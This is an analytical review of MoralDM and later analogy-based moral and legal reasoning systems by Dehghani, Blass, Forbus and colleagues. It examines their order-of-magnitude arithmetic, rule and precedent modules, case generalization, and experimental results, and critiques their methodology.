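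The same thing happens with any two positive numbers. For 150 and 200, k is 0.25 and ε is ⅓. The difference is 50, and the tolerance is also 50 (0.25 × 200). A protected value raises k to 0.58 and the tolerance to 117, so the numbers are close. Without a protected value, k falls to −0.08, and the numbers are distant.

The formula guarantees that both pairs start exactly on the border between close and distant. If a is the smaller number, k × b = (1 − a/b) × b = b − a, so the tolerance always equals the difference. Any increase in k then makes the numbers close, and any decrease makes them distant, regardless of the size of the numbers or of ε. With no other adjustment, the protected value alone determines whether the numbers count as close or distant.

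The negative k in the second example probably arises because MoralDM adds a ratio to k as if it were an amount. Its ε is a ratio between k and 1 − k, just as ε in Dague's system corresponds to the ratio k₁/k₂. For any k strictly between 0 and 1, either adding or subtracting ε takes k outside its permitted range.

### Acting on the bomb or on the guest

MoralDM adjusts k a second time to account for the dilemma's causal structure. This adjustment is meant to capture Waldmann and Dieterich's finding about where people intervene, but the group's accounts differ on what the finding was and how the program should reflect it.

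| Account | Reported finding: people are more sensitive to quantity when acting on | Program is more sensitive when acting on | Program's response to indirect harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehghani and colleagues, *Order of Magnitude Reasoning* | The victim | The victim | Less sensitive |
| Dehghani and colleagues, *An Integrated Reasoning Approach* | The source of harm | The victim | More sensitive |
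| Dehghani and colleagues, *MoralDM* | The victim | The victim | Less sensitive |
| Dehghani, dissertation | The victim | The source of harm | Less sensitive |

The original experiments settle the first question, since Waldmann and Dieterich's participants were more willing to minimize the number of victims when they could do so by acting on the source of harm. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach* reports this finding correctly, but its program does the opposite. The dissertation misreports the finding in its background chapter, although its program behaves as the participants did.

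Waldmann and Dieterich discuss Royzman and Baron's claim that people prefer indirect harm to direct harm, and argue that their own theory explains the evidence for it. They did not test whether indirect harm makes a difference. If Royzman and Baron are right, people should be more willing to act for the greater number when the harm is indirect, a prediction that only *An Integrated Reasoning Approach* reflects.

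The dissertation gets the direction of the main finding right, so we use its steps for the restaurant dilemmas. The numbers are 1 and 9, which give k = 0.89 and ε = 0.125. In the patio case, the protected value adds ε and acting on the bomb subtracts it, which puts the numbers back on the border. The printed rule counts the border as close, so the program should refuse to throw the bomb, whereas most people accept throwing it.

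Keeping the minus sign brings the program's answers into line with the majority's in the two restaurant cases, but not in the convoy case. The difference between −1 and 9 is 10. In the patio case the tolerance is 8, so the numbers are distant and the program should throw the bomb. In the guest case, the protected value and acting on a victim each add ε, which raises the tolerance to 10.25, so the program should refuse. For the convoy, the difference is 1,100 and the tolerance is 1,011, so the program should redirect the trucks, which most participants would not do. No single treatment of the signs gives the majority's answer in all three dilemmas. The dissertation refers readers to a program file for the complete rules, so the program may have computed something the text does not describe.

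### Bans, exchange rates and thresholds

A small change would let the quantities affect the decision. MoralDM could compare deaths caused with deaths prevented, and set k before processing the numbers. Suppose k is 0.95 for someone with a protected value against killing. For the convoy, 100 and 1,000 differ by 900, which is within the tolerance of 950, so this person would refuse to redirect it. If only 10 people would die in the first camp, the difference would be 990, and the person would redirect the convoy.

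Ritov and Baron's dam scenario could supply a value for k. A person's score is the largest loss they would accept divided by the amount that accepting it would save, and k would be 1 minus that score.

When k is 0.95, the person acts only if acting prevents more than 20 deaths for each one it causes. That ratio is high, but the person is still willing to trade. In choices like these, any fixed k below 1 leads to the same decisions as giving extra weight to the deaths one causes. k must equal 1 for the person to refuse however many deaths acting would prevent.

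That extreme is a form of strict priority, in which one consideration comes first and others matter only when it doesn't settle the question. Dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. The objection to infinite utility doesn't apply to a strict ban on killing, because people can obey the ban by not killing anyone and still have time and money for other things.

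Under a threshold, by contrast, a ban holds only until enough is at stake. *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making* (Bartels, 2008) quotes the legal philosopher Charles Fried, who allowed that killing an innocent person might be right if it saved a whole nation. Fried denied that this makes right and wrong a matter of degree, arguing that the usual moral categories no longer apply in a catastrophe.

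The table compares these rules in three dilemmas. The threshold of 50,000 lives is arbitrary. The last column uses the method in Dehghani's appendix, with the signs ignored and no adjustment for causal structure.

| Deaths caused and prevented | Strict ban | Exchange rate of 20 to 1 (k = 0.95) | Ban up to 50,000 lives | MoralDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 1,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
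| 1 and 1,000 | Refuse | Act | Refuse | Refuse |
| 10,000 and 100,000 | Refuse | Refuse | Act | Refuse |

MoralDM gives the same answers as the strict ban. Fixing k would turn MoralDM into the exchange rate, but no value of k would produce the threshold, because order-of-magnitude relations depend only on the ratio between two quantities. For example, 100 and 1,000 stand in the same relation as 10,000 and 100,000. To represent a catastrophe, MoralDM would also have to compare the number at risk with a fixed benchmark.

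### Whether people with protected values ignore consequences

The evidence for an unconditional ban is weak. Protected values look absolute partly because of how psychologists identify them. Participants count as having one if they say that, for example, causing the extinction of a fish species is "not acceptable no matter how great the benefits". They react more flexibly to particular cases.

Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon asked people about pushing a man to his death to stop a virus that would kill billions. Bartels reports that 68% said this would break a moral rule, but only 24% said it would be wrong, all things considered.

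Bartels's first experiment used less extreme numbers. Seventy-one students read 14 dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers won't find and kill everyone hiding in a cellar. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean more willingness to sacrifice one person for the others, the average was 0.45 when six people would otherwise die and 0.54 when 20 would. When the story again involved six people and the same act but described the harm vividly, with the baby struggling to breathe, the average was 0.37.

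Two more experiments measured protected values directly. Students rated decisions by government officials from 1 (strongly disapprove) to 8 (strongly approve). In a version of the dam scenario where saving 20 species would kill 16 others, one official opens the dam after calculating the losses, and another leaves it closed to avoid killing any fish.

In the first of these experiments, 48 students judged each decision by itself. They rated harmful actions 5.39 on average when they had no protected value for the resource, and 4.30 when they had one. Protected values made almost no difference to ratings of inaction (4.17 and 4.07). About two months later, 32 of the students returned and saw both officials' decisions side by side. They preferred action in all seven scenarios, whether or not they had a protected value. They rated inaction lower where they had a protected value (3.55) than where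 they had none (3.96), perhaps because the value made the larger loss harder to accept.

A strict ban cannot explain the side-by-side ratings, because the official who opens the dam knowingly kills 16 species. A fixed exchange rate doesn't fit well either, because the revised rule would need a k below 0.2 to favor opening the dam, and it would then also require redirecting the convoy, which most participants refused to do. However, approving of an official's decision is different from making it oneself. The two experiments show that people with protected values can care about consequences, but because every scenario had the same 80% ratio of losses, they don't show how many lives or species would change those people's minds.

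Where people direct their attention seems to affect their choices as much as the quantities do. Dehghani cites Bartels and Medin on this point, but MoralDM has no input for attention. The program receives a description of the dilemma and a list of the culture's protected values, which includes people dying, species going extinct and factory workers losing their jobs. Each value is either on the list or not, so the program gives the same answer for everyone in the culture, however the question is framed. In the convoy dilemma, that answer doesn't account for the 37% who did not refuse to redirect the convoy.

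## MoralDM, which combines rules with analogies

MoralDM passes the result of its order-of-magnitude comparison to two modules that work in parallel. One applies rules, a process Dehghani and colleagues call first-principles reasoning, and the other uses SME to look for precedents. The rules summarize how participants in psychology experiments tend to choose, so they are not principles in a philosopher's sense. MoralDM then combines the decisions that the two modules propose. The food convoy dilemma, in which redirecting the trucks saves 1,000 people but 100 others die, illustrates how the program works.

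### From a story to a pair of options

Before MoralDM can process a dilemma, a researcher rewrites it in simplified English. In the simplified convoy text, 1,000 people in a second camp will die, "you" can save them by ordering the convoy to go there, and the order will cause 100 people in the first camp to die. A language system called EA NLU turns these sentences into formal statements, with the researcher choosing among possible readings. Without the details, the result looks like this:

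| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CHOICES(decision, order) | One option is to order the convoy to the second camp |
| CHOICES(decision, inaction) | The other option is to do nothing |
| CAUSES(CHOSEN(order), SAVE(1,000 people)) | Giving the order saves the 1,000 |
| CAUSES(order, DIE(100 people)) | The order also causes 100 deaths |
| CAUSES(CHOSEN(inaction), DIE(1,000 people)) | If you do nothing, the 1,000 die |

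EA NLU infers the option of doing nothing, which the simplified text never mentions. It makes this inference because the text describes something "you" can do and the deaths that will follow if you don't.

MoralDM then checks for protected values. It uses 1.2 million facts about everyday objects and events from ResearchCyc, Cycorp's database of common knowledge, and a list of protected values that the researchers added. The list in Dehghani's dissertation has ten entries, each pairing a kind of thing with a kind of event, such as a forest with deforestation. For each option, the program works out the resulting event and whom or what it affects, then looks for that pair on the list. The convoy dilemma matches the entry that pairs a person with dying.

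Some entries are oddly specific, such as one that pairs an army with operating in a nature reserve. Ritov and Baron's scenarios include one about a nature preserve, so someone may have added the entry to handle it. If so, we can learn little from the list about how the program would handle an unfamiliar dilemma.

Next, the order-of-magnitude module compares the options' utilities and labels them "close to" each other. The published arithmetic does not support this label, but the remaining steps use only the label.

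### Three methods for deciding by rule

The rules contain three methods, and at most one of them applies to any dilemma.

| Method | When it applies | What it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | No protected value | The option with the higher utility |
| Pure-deontological | A protected value, and utilities that are not distant | The option that does not violate the protected value |
| Utilitarian-deontological | A protected value, and distant utilities | The option with the higher utility |

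Only the pure-deontological method can select the option with the lower utility. It applies to the convoy, and it selects inaction.

But people die whichever option MoralDM selects. Inaction avoids violating the protected value only if causing 100 deaths violates it and letting 1,000 people die does not. The rules printed in Dehghani's dissertation show how the program makes this assumption. The pure-deontological rule selects an option if it involves a protected value, the utilities are not distant, and the option is an inaction. Doing nothing for the 1,000 meets all three conditions. The rule has omission bias built in, because it checks for the label "inaction" without working out which option violates the protected value.

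A rule of this kind cannot represent people whose protected values oblige them to step in, like those Tanner and Medin described. Dehghani encountered this problem when 270 people in Iran answered four of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas. Most participants in the original study would not redirect the convoy. In Iran, 67% of participants held human life as a protected value, and 79% of them would redirect the convoy. Likewise, 81% of those with a protected value for fish would let some species die out to save others. The preference for inaction appeared only in the dilemmas about a forest (89%) and factory jobs (85%).

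Many of the Iranians who chose to act said it was justified to sacrifice a smaller group to save a larger one. Dehghani therefore added a fourth method, which selects an act that sacrifices something for a greater good if the culture considers such a sacrifice moral. MoralDM then matched the Iranian answers in all four dilemmas. Dehghani wrote the method after seeing the answers, so the match shows that the program can represent this pattern but doesn't show that it could have predicted it.

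### Finding precedents

While the rules are running, the analogy module uses SME to compare the convoy dilemma with every solved case in the library. In Dehghani and colleagues' example, the precedent is a dilemma about road-safety funding.

| Part of the dilemma | Traffic funding (base) | Food convoy (target) |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Transfer funds to another area | Redirect the convoy to another camp |
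| Lives the act saves | 200 | 1,000 |
| Lives the act costs | 50 | 100 |
| Relation between the utilities | Close to | Close to |
| Decision | Do nothing | Do nothing (inferred) |

SME aligns the two acts with each other and the two inactions with each other. The traffic case records a decision to do nothing, so SME generates the same decision for the convoy as a candidate inference.

MoralDM accepts the inference only if the cases meet two conditions. Their normalized similarity score must be above a threshold, and both must have the same order-of-magnitude relation between their utilities. If one pair of utilities is close and the other distant, the two dilemmas probably call for different methods, so the precedent's verdict may not carry over. (The check on the hero's intention, which MoralDM needed for the Iranian stories, was a later addition.)

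The second condition probably excluded few precedents in the group's tests, because all the test dilemmas involved protected values. Under the published formula, a protected value makes two numbers count as close unless the causal structure changes the result.

Dehghani reports trying thresholds from 0.35 to 0.60 on four dilemmas picked at random from the experiments, and keeping the threshold that worked best, 0.45. Tuning a program on part of its own test usually makes the results look better than they would on new material. The margin could also be narrow. In the dissertation's version of the convoy example, the precedent is a dilemma about moving financial support from a factory with 50 workers to one with 500. The two cases score 0.474, so the next threshold Dehghani tried, 0.50, would have rejected the analogy.

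When several precedents qualify, each counts as one vote, and the module selects the option with the most votes. It uses similarity again only to break ties, by selecting the option whose precedents have the higher average similarity score. Suppose three precedents with scores of 0.46, 0.48 and 0.50 favor doing nothing, and one with a score of 0.95 favors acting. The module selects inaction by three votes to one. A nearly identical case therefore counts no more than one that barely qualifies, whereas Jonsen's casuist would give most weight to the closest case.

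If no stored case meets the conditions, the analogy module gives no answer. The library starts empty, so the rules have to solve the first dilemma. MoralDM can then store the case with its verdict and the reasons for it. For the factory dilemma, the stored reasons are that both options involve a protected value, that the utilities are not distant, and that the chosen option is an inaction. So when the module copies "do nothing" from the factory to the convoy, it reuses a verdict that the rules produced.

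In *MoralDM*, Dehghani and colleagues reverse the traffic example, with the convoy as the solved case and the traffic funding as the new one. Either dilemma can serve as the precedent for the other, as long as the precedent has already been decided by some other means.

### Combining the two answers

The 2008 version of MoralDM combines the modules' answers as follows:

| Rules | Analogies | MoralDM's decision |
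|---|---|---|
| An answer | The same answer | That answer |
| An answer | A different answer | The rules' answer |
| An answer | No answer | The rules' answer |
| No answer | An answer | The analogies' answer |
| No answer | No answer | None |

In the convoy dilemma both modules select inaction, so MoralDM does too.

### The experiments

Dehghani and colleagues tested the program in three experiments, counting the majority's choice in the original studies as correct. The first two experiments compared the whole program with each module by itself.

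| Experiment | Dilemmas | MoralDM correct | Rules alone | Analogies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Second | 12 | 11 | 8 | 11 |

The first experiment used eight dilemmas, four from Ritov and Baron and four from Waldmann and Dieterich. EA NLU translated them, and the researchers added each case to the library once MoralDM had decided it correctly. The analogy module failed on the first dilemma because the library was still empty. It failed on two others because their causal structure was too different from the stored cases. One of these was the torpedo dilemma. Dehghani explains that destroying the torpedo removes the threat itself, which has no counterpart in the convoy dilemma. The rules gave the right answer in all three dilemmas where analogy failed.

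The program's exact decisions in the dilemmas from Waldmann and Dieterich are unclear. Dehghani and colleagues write that participants preferred the option with the lower utility in all eight cases, but Waldmann and Dieterich's students tended to favor destroying the torpedo, which saves more lives. *MoralDM* suggests one explanation, since it treats each pair of dilemmas as a single choice, for example between throwing the bomb and throwing the guest, which no student in the original study faced. The rules were right on all four such choices and the analogies on three.

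The second experiment used 12 of Ritov and Baron's scenarios, on subjects such as civil rights, traffic accidents and Israeli settlements. The rules gave no answer to four of them, and the analogy module answered three of those four correctly.

The researchers use the settlements scenario to show how an analogy can fill a gap in the rules. The program had no information that Israelis might regard land as a protected value, so its rules could not handle the case. The analogy module matched the scenario with others, including the one about the nature preserve, and copied their verdict, which was also the participants' answer.

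The published rules do not fully explain this success. If MoralDM found no protected value, the utilitarian method should have selected the option with the higher utility, giving a wrong answer rather than none. The program should also have labeled the utilities distant, while those in the nature preserve case were presumably close, so the second condition should have blocked the analogy. Something the papers do not describe, perhaps in how the researchers encoded the scenario, must have allowed the match.

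EA NLU could translate only four of the 12 scenarios, so the researchers wrote the formal descriptions of the other eight by hand. This increases what they call tailorability, the risk that researchers encode examples in whatever way makes their program succeed. The four translated scenarios were presumably the ones from the first experiment, all of which the rules had solved. If so, every scenario that the analogies solved and the rules did not was one that the researchers had encoded themselves.

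A more serious problem is that the right answer hardly varied. Blass and Forbus later pointed out that, apart from Waldmann and Dieterich's trolley-like dilemmas, the right answer was "do nothing" in all the group's test cases, so a system could do well on those cases by chance. A program that always did nothing would have scored 12 out of 12 in the second experiment, one more than MoralDM. The researchers report statistically significant results for MoralDM, but their figures fit a comparison with tossing a coin, which gets eight out of eight about once in 256 attempts and is a much easier standard to beat than constant inaction.

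The lack of variety also makes the analogy module's score difficult to interpret. In *MoralDM*, Dehghani and colleagues explain that the module compared each of the 12 scenarios with the other 11, which already had their verdicts. (The researchers must have supplied at least one of these verdicts, because neither module could solve that scenario.) If every verdict in the library is "do nothing", any precedent that qualifies will produce the right answer. The experiment therefore shows that the module usually found an acceptable match and aligned the two inactions, but not that it found the right precedent. The result would have been the same whether the nature preserve was a good analogy for the settlements or a poor one.

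The researchers chose these dilemmas because people's answers to them depart from maximizing utility. Every dilemma involves a protected value, so the tests never used the plain utilitarian method. They therefore do not show whether MoralDM can recognize an ordinary choice in which no protected value is at stake and people prefer the better outcome.

The third experiment tested whether the analogy module improves as its library grows. The researchers built a library from every possible selection of one to seven of the eight dilemmas in the first experiment, which gave 254 libraries (8 with one case, 28 with two, 56 with three, and so on). They then ran the analogy module, without the rules, on every dilemma missing from each library, for a total of 1,016 tests.

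Larger case libraries led to more correct answers, with a correlation of 0.97 between library size and the percentage correct. The module also left fewer dilemmas unanswered (correlation −0.95). Wrong answers rose from 18% to 25%, but the change was not statistically significant. The extra correct answers therefore came from dilemmas that the module would otherwise have left unanswered.

Blass and Forbus put the module's best accuracy in this experiment at 75%. With seven stored cases there are only eight tests, so this would mean six right answers. Each correlation is based on only seven library sizes, and all 1,016 tests reuse the same eight dilemmas. The trend is clear for those dilemmas, but it is weak evidence of how the module would do on others. Blass and Forbus attribute all eight dilemmas to Waldmann and Dieterich, whereas Dehghani says that four were Ritov and Baron's.

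### Why the rules win a conflict

Dehghani and colleagues do not argue for giving the rules priority, but their results suggest that doing so removes errors without adding any. In the first two experiments, the rules sometimes gave no answer but never gave a wrong one. The analogy module did give wrong answers, and in the first experiment the rules corrected them.

The rules' test results are less impressive than they look, because the rules and much of the test came from the same research. Ritov and Baron had found that people with protected values tend to prefer inaction. MoralDM's developers wrote a rule that selects inaction when a dilemma involves a protected value, then tested it on Ritov and Baron's scenarios.

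The 2008 MoralDM program is mainly a rule-based system, with analogy as its fallback. Because the rules take priority, precedents can help the program answer a dilemma that the rules cannot handle, but they cannot overturn an answer that the rules give. If the rules are wrong about a kind of case, the program cannot learn this from examples. The analogy module changed the outcome in three of the 16 different dilemmas in *MoralDM*.

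This also affects Dehghani's broader claim that experience shifts a decision maker from calculating outcomes to recognizing familiar situations. The dissertation presents the third experiment as evidence for that claim, but the experiment ran the analogy module by itself. The complete 2008 program would still have used the rules for every dilemma they could answer, however large the library became.

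Dehghani's dissertation changes how MoralDM decides when its modules give different answers. The program now checks how similar the new dilemma is to its closest precedent. If the two are very similar, it follows the analogy, and otherwise it follows the rules. The simulation of the Iranian stories depended on this change, because under the 2008 arrangement the program's self-interested rules would have overridden the traditional stories in every version.

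The change lets a close precedent act as an exception to a rule, but it also makes misleading similarity more dangerous. The two restaurant dilemmas are very alike, so the verdict on throwing the bomb could override a rule that correctly forbids throwing the guest, unless one of the other conditions excluded it. Blass and Forbus later used rules only to prepare the descriptions and left the final decision to analogy, which made choosing the right precedent far more important.

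## Retrieving and generalizing from many cases

The 2008 version of MoralDM looked for precedents by running SME on every case in its library. This guaranteed that it considered the best one, and took only seven comparisons because the library held seven cases. A library the size of a person's memory would require vastly more comparisons, nearly all of them wasted. Blass and Forbus therefore added one program that picks out a few promising cases for SME and another that merges similar cases so there are fewer to search.

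People also search a large memory, and they often recall an unhelpful situation. Surface similarity, such as a shared setting, largely determines which earlier situations come to mind. Structural similarity matters more afterwards, when people choose which of those situations to reason from. Someone who knows one of the restaurant dilemmas will probably recall it when they encounter the other.

### A fast search followed by a careful one

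The search program is MAC/FAC, short for "many are called but few are chosen", which Forbus, Gentner and Law published in the 1990s. Its first stage compares cases only by which predicates occur and how often, ignoring how the parts of a description fit together. It multiplies the two cases' counts for each predicate and adds up the products, which is quick enough to do for a whole library. Up to three of the highest-scoring cases go on to the second stage, where SME aligns each with the new case. MAC/FAC returns the best match, plus up to two others if their scores are close.

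The table shows a simplified first stage applied to the fullest version of the earlier bomb and bone marrow descriptions, which includes the relation MEANS and two details of the setting. The new case is the one about throwing a guest.

| Predicate | Guest case (new) | Patio case | Bone marrow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOES, ACTS-ON, CAUSES, PREVENTS, THREATENS | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| HARMED | 2 | 2 | 2 |
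| Threat is a bomb, victim is a restaurant guest | 1 each | 1 each | 0 |
| MEANS | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score against the guest case | | 11 | 10 |

The patio case scores one point higher in the first stage, which counts MEANS once, like any other predicate. Given the same descriptions, SME scores the bone marrow case much higher. Both cases would still reach SME here, since three can go through, and SME would rank them correctly. But if the library held several more stories about bombs in restaurants, the bone marrow case might not reach SME.

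Gentner and Forbus (2025) list the frequent retrieval of surface matches among the findings about people that MAC/FAC reproduces. This is a strength in a model of memory, but a program that copies its verdict from whatever it retrieves may end up copying from a case that is only superficially similar.

### Merging cases into generalizations

Blass and Forbus addressed this by searching generalizations instead of single cases. The Sequential Analogical Generalization Engine (SAGE) builds these generalizations one case at a time. When a case arrives, SAGE uses MAC/FAC to find the most similar stored item. If their similarity score is above a set threshold, SAGE merges the two and replaces entities that differ, such as a bomb and a train, with a single abstract entity. Otherwise it stores the new case separately, and a later case may still merge with it. Each fact in a generalization has a probability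 equal to the share of the merged cases that contained it.

Suppose SAGE merges three of Waldmann and Dieterich's dilemmas in which someone acts on the victims: throwing a guest onto a bomb, pushing a bus in front of a train, and ordering soldiers to steer their boat into a torpedo's path. The last column shows the result of adding the bone marrow case.

| Fact | Guest | Bus | Boat | Probability after three cases | After the bone marrow case |
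|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The act uses the victims as a means | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The victims are in a vehicle | No | Yes | Yes | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| The threat is a bomb | Yes | No | No | 0.33 | 0.25 |

When SME compares a generalization with a new case, it uses only the facts above a cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.6, which Blass and Forbus adopted in later work, the bomb drops out after three cases and the vehicle after four. Irrelevant details tend to drop out as cases are added, unless the cases happen to share them.

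A useful generalization depends heavily on merging the right cases. If SAGE combined the two restaurant dilemmas, it would assign "uses the victim as a means" a probability of 0.5, and the generalization would lose the only fact that distinguishes the two cases.

### Eight dilemmas in confusable pairs

Blass and Forbus tested these programs on all eight of Waldmann and Dieterich's dilemmas. For each dilemma, three of the other seven had the same pattern and verdict (its matches), and four, including its twin, had the opposite verdict (its confounds). As in MoralDM's third experiment, they tested each dilemma with every possible library drawn from the other seven, for a total of 1,016 tests of each method.

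They compared four methods. One ran MAC/FAC on SAGE's generalizations, one on single cases, and one on both. The fourth ran SME on every stored case, as the 2008 program had done, to show the best result possible.

All four used a new consistency check. Before accepting a precedent, the program checks whether anything it would copy into the new case contradicts that case's description. If so, it rejects the precedent and tries the next. If MAC/FAC runs out of candidates, it searches once more, leaving out the rejected cases.

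| Method | Correlation of accuracy with library size | Correct with seven stored cases | Tests needing a second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalizations | 0.40 | 8 of 8 | 25% |
| Generalizations and single cases | 0.30 | 8 of 8 | 25% |
| Single cases | 0.32 | 6 of 8 | 35% |
| Every case compared | 0.40 | 8 of 8 | Does not apply |

Searching generalizations did exactly as well as comparing every case. With one to four stored cases, the method made no significant difference. With five to seven cases, those two methods beat the other two, even after correcting for multiple comparisons (p < 0.0167). Across all library sizes, the effect of method fell just short of significance (p = 0.055), but its interaction with library size was significant (p < 0.05). These p-values probably overstate the evidence, since every test reuses the same eight dilemmas.

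Searching generalizations also took the fewest consistency checks, and it was the only one of the three MAC/FAC methods for which the number of checks did not grow with the library. Searching the mixed library took the most checks of the three.

The single-case method became less accurate as cases were added. Blass and Forbus explain in their supplement that its accuracy fell from nearly 100% with four stored cases to 75% with seven. With four cases, two searches are usually enough to cover the whole library. With seven, all four confounds are present, and the program can use up both searches on them before it reaches a match. They expect the method to improve steadily in larger libraries, but the experiment gives no evidence of that.

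Accuracy rose with library size because larger libraries were more likely to contain a match. According to the supplement, all the methods were close to 100% accurate if the library held at least one match, and none could answer without one. The calculated chance of having a match is 43% for a library of one case, 71% for two, 89% for three, 97% for four, and 100% for five or more. A method that answered correctly whenever a match was present, and otherwise gave no answer, would produce a correlation of 0.40 between library size and accuracy, which is the figure reported for generalizations. There is no sign that the generalizations themselves improved.

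Generalizing helped by improving retrieval. Merging cases leaves fewer items to search and removes details, such as the bomb, that cause the first stage to retrieve the wrong cases. A library of seven cases is small enough to search exhaustively, so this result doesn't show whether the benefit would hold for thousands.

### What the program learned and what it was given

The consistency check meant that a method could give the right answer or no answer, but never a wrong one. To see why, consider what each stored case contained. Besides the verdict, the researchers added a justification. For throwing the bomb onto the patio, it goes roughly as follows:

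- Both throwing the bomb and doing nothing violate a protected value.
- Neither option affects significantly more people than the other.
- The person is directly responsible for throwing the bomb, but not for doing nothing.
- Throwing the bomb prevents another bad outcome.
- The harm is not used as the means of preventing that outcome.
- Therefore, throwing the bomb is the right choice.

If the program retrieves this case for the dilemma about throwing a guest, SME copies the whole justification across, including the statement that the harm is not a means. The description of the guest case includes the statement that the harm is a means, so the program finds a contradiction and rejects the precedent. It rejects all the confounds in the same way.

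This safeguard is useful because the system gives no answer instead of following a misleading precedent. It works only if the new case's description is correct on the decisive point. In the experiment it always was, because before comparing any cases the system had used rules to determine whether each option involved a protected value, how many people it affected, whether it was an action or an omission, and whether the harm was a means or a side effect. If the rules had mislabeled the guest's death as a side effect, the check would not have blocked the wrong verdict.

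Blass and Forbus write that their system followed the principle of double effect "without being given it explicitly". This is true in that nobody wrote a general rule forbidding harm used as a means, but each stored case contained an instance of that rule, including its conclusion. The justifications for the two restaurant dilemmas have the same structure and differ in only one condition, whether the harm is a means. Replacing "throwing the bomb" with "the act" in the patio justification gives the permissive half of the principle. Since a single matching case was usually enough for a correct answer, the program did not need to discover the principle by comparing cases.

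Although nobody labeled the cases by category, SAGE grouped together stories about bombs, trains, viruses and torpedoes that share a justification. The researchers supplied the idea that means and side effects matter, the label for each dilemma, and the link between the label and the verdict.

The justification also leaves out double effect's condition that the good must compensate for the harm. The patio case even records no significant difference between one person and nine. In every dilemma in the set, the act saves more people than it harms, so none of them tests whether the program can recognize an act that does too little good to justify its harm.

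Blass and Forbus call their results preliminary and acknowledge that the simple descriptions, the narrow subject and the ready-made rules about protected values made the task easier. They suggest that a program might eventually learn the precomputed facts by generalization too.

### Chains of small analogies

The researchers also had to edit the descriptions by hand to add facts that a reader of the story would take for granted, such as that the passengers die when a trolley hits a bus. In the doctoral thesis plan *Interactive Learning and Analogical Chaining for Moral and Commonsense Reasoning*, Blass (2016) proposed having the program fill such gaps by analogy as well. If someone drops a brick on a person, one small stored case would suggest that the person is hurt, and another that a hurt person becomes unhappy.

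This was part of a larger plan to model an individual user's morals. The user would tell the program a moral story, and the program would collect similar stories from the public. The user would then pick those that illustrated the same principle, and the rest would serve as near misses that marked the principle's limits. For each story, the program would predict the user's verdict. It would count as having mastered that area once its predictions consistently matched the user's verdicts and the core facts of its generalization stopped changing. The plan leaves open whether SAGE could capture moral subtleties.

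Blass and Forbus tested common-sense reasoning in *Modeling Commonsense Reasoning via Analogical Chaining* (2016). They wrote 32 small cases, called common sense units, of two to eight facts each. Their program retrieves a unit, adds its inferences to the description of the situation, and searches again with the expanded description. In one test question, a mother called an ambulance, and the program had to decide whether her son lost his cat or fell out of bed. It needed three units to answer: people call an ambulance when someone they love is hurt, mothers love their sons, and falling out of bed hurts.

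The program answered six of seven questions from the Choice of Plausible Alternatives, a standard test. It solved the seventh, about an ambulance, only after the researchers deleted two facts about who possessed what. While working on that question, it also considered that the harm might be a loud concert. The researchers had chosen the questions, written units to suit them along with some distractors, and edited the causal statements by hand.

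Later work made it easier to teach the program new units. In *Natural Language Instruction for Analogical Reasoning*, Blass and Forbus (2016) describe adding them through stories of one to three simple sentences. But odd inferences remained a problem. In *Analogies versus Rules in Cognitive Architecture*, Forbus, Hinrichs and colleagues (2020) write that chaining can lead to "bizarre conclusions at times", and that limits in their language system kept them from running the full test.

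An unsound link in a chain of analogies matters more in a moral case than in a quiz, because the consistency check relies on the facts in the description. If the chain supplied those facts, a wrong inference about who would be hurt could make the program reject a good precedent or accept a poor one.

### Court cases that come without reasons

Blass's research then moved from moral dilemmas to law, where courts had already decided many real cases. *The Illinois Intentional Tort Qualitative Dataset* (Blass and Forbus, 2022) collects Illinois decisions dating back to 1870. The experiments used 100 claims, 17 for assault, 40 for battery and 43 for trespass. The court found someone liable in 71 of them. The researchers simplified the facts of each case by hand, and a language program turned the sentences into formal statements.

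These descriptions record what happened and who was liable, but not why, because the language program could not express the connection between the facts and the verdict. The cases therefore lacked the deep structure that the justifications had provided in 2015, and without it SAGE could not identify which cases belonged together. Blass and Forbus, in *Conclusion-Verified Analogical Schema Induction* (2022), report that with a similarity threshold of just 0.1, only 3 of 29 successful trespass claims merged. With a threshold of 0.01, more merged, but the resulting generalizations contained little about trespass.

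One bad merger combined two trespass cases. In *Trout v. Bank of Belleville*, a motorcyclist rode into a bank's parking lot at night, hit a chain and died. In *Conklin v. Newman*, a neighbor destroyed a fence that stood partly on the plaintiff's land. The trespasser is the plaintiff in *Trout* and the defendant in *Conklin*, but SME matched the two plaintiffs because each owned something and both stories include a death.

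The researchers replaced the similarity threshold with a test of whether a comparison is useful. The revised program hides the verdict of the incoming case, compares the case with a stored one, and merges the two only if the comparison produces the hidden verdict. It built nine trespass generalizations, four of which contained every fact needed to establish trespass. SAGE built five, and none contained every necessary fact. For assault and battery, the two programs produced equal numbers of complete generalizations. Blass and Forbus do not offer the revision as a model of how people learn.

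In *Analogical Reasoning, Generalization, and Rule Learning for Common Law Reasoning* (2023), Blass and Forbus used the new generalizations in three ways to decide each claim based on the others. The first, direct analogy, copies the conclusion of the closest case or generalization. The second compares the claim only with generalizations of successful claims. If the new case lacks only the generalization's verdict, the claim succeeds. If it lacks other facts too, the program treats them as unmet requirements and the claim fails. The third turns each generalization into an if-then rule and applies all the rules.

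To get a successful claim right, a program had to identify the wrongdoer, the victim, and the act. Under a more lenient standard, it had to identify the wrongdoer and either the victim or the act. The researchers also let the analogy methods check their answers against the court's and try again, up to six times. Because there are 100 claims, the totals in the table are also percentages.

| Method | Correct on first answer | Successful claims (of 71) | Failed claims (of 29) | Correct within six tries |
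|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rules | 47 | 23 | 24 | Not tested |
| Direct analogy, strict | 17 | 14 | 3 | 46 |
| Direct analogy, lenient | 28 | 20 | 8 | 72 |
| Missing facts, strict | 28 | 2 | 26 | 35 |
| Missing facts, most lenient | 41 | 20 | 21 | 71 |
| legalBERT | 33 | 23 | 10 | Not tested |
| GPT-J | 12 | 11 | 1 | 52 |

(The most lenient version of the missing-facts method also tolerates two missing facts before it rejects a claim. The last two rows are language models that served as a comparison, with legalBERT choosing among four possible answers. Both are far weaker than current models.)

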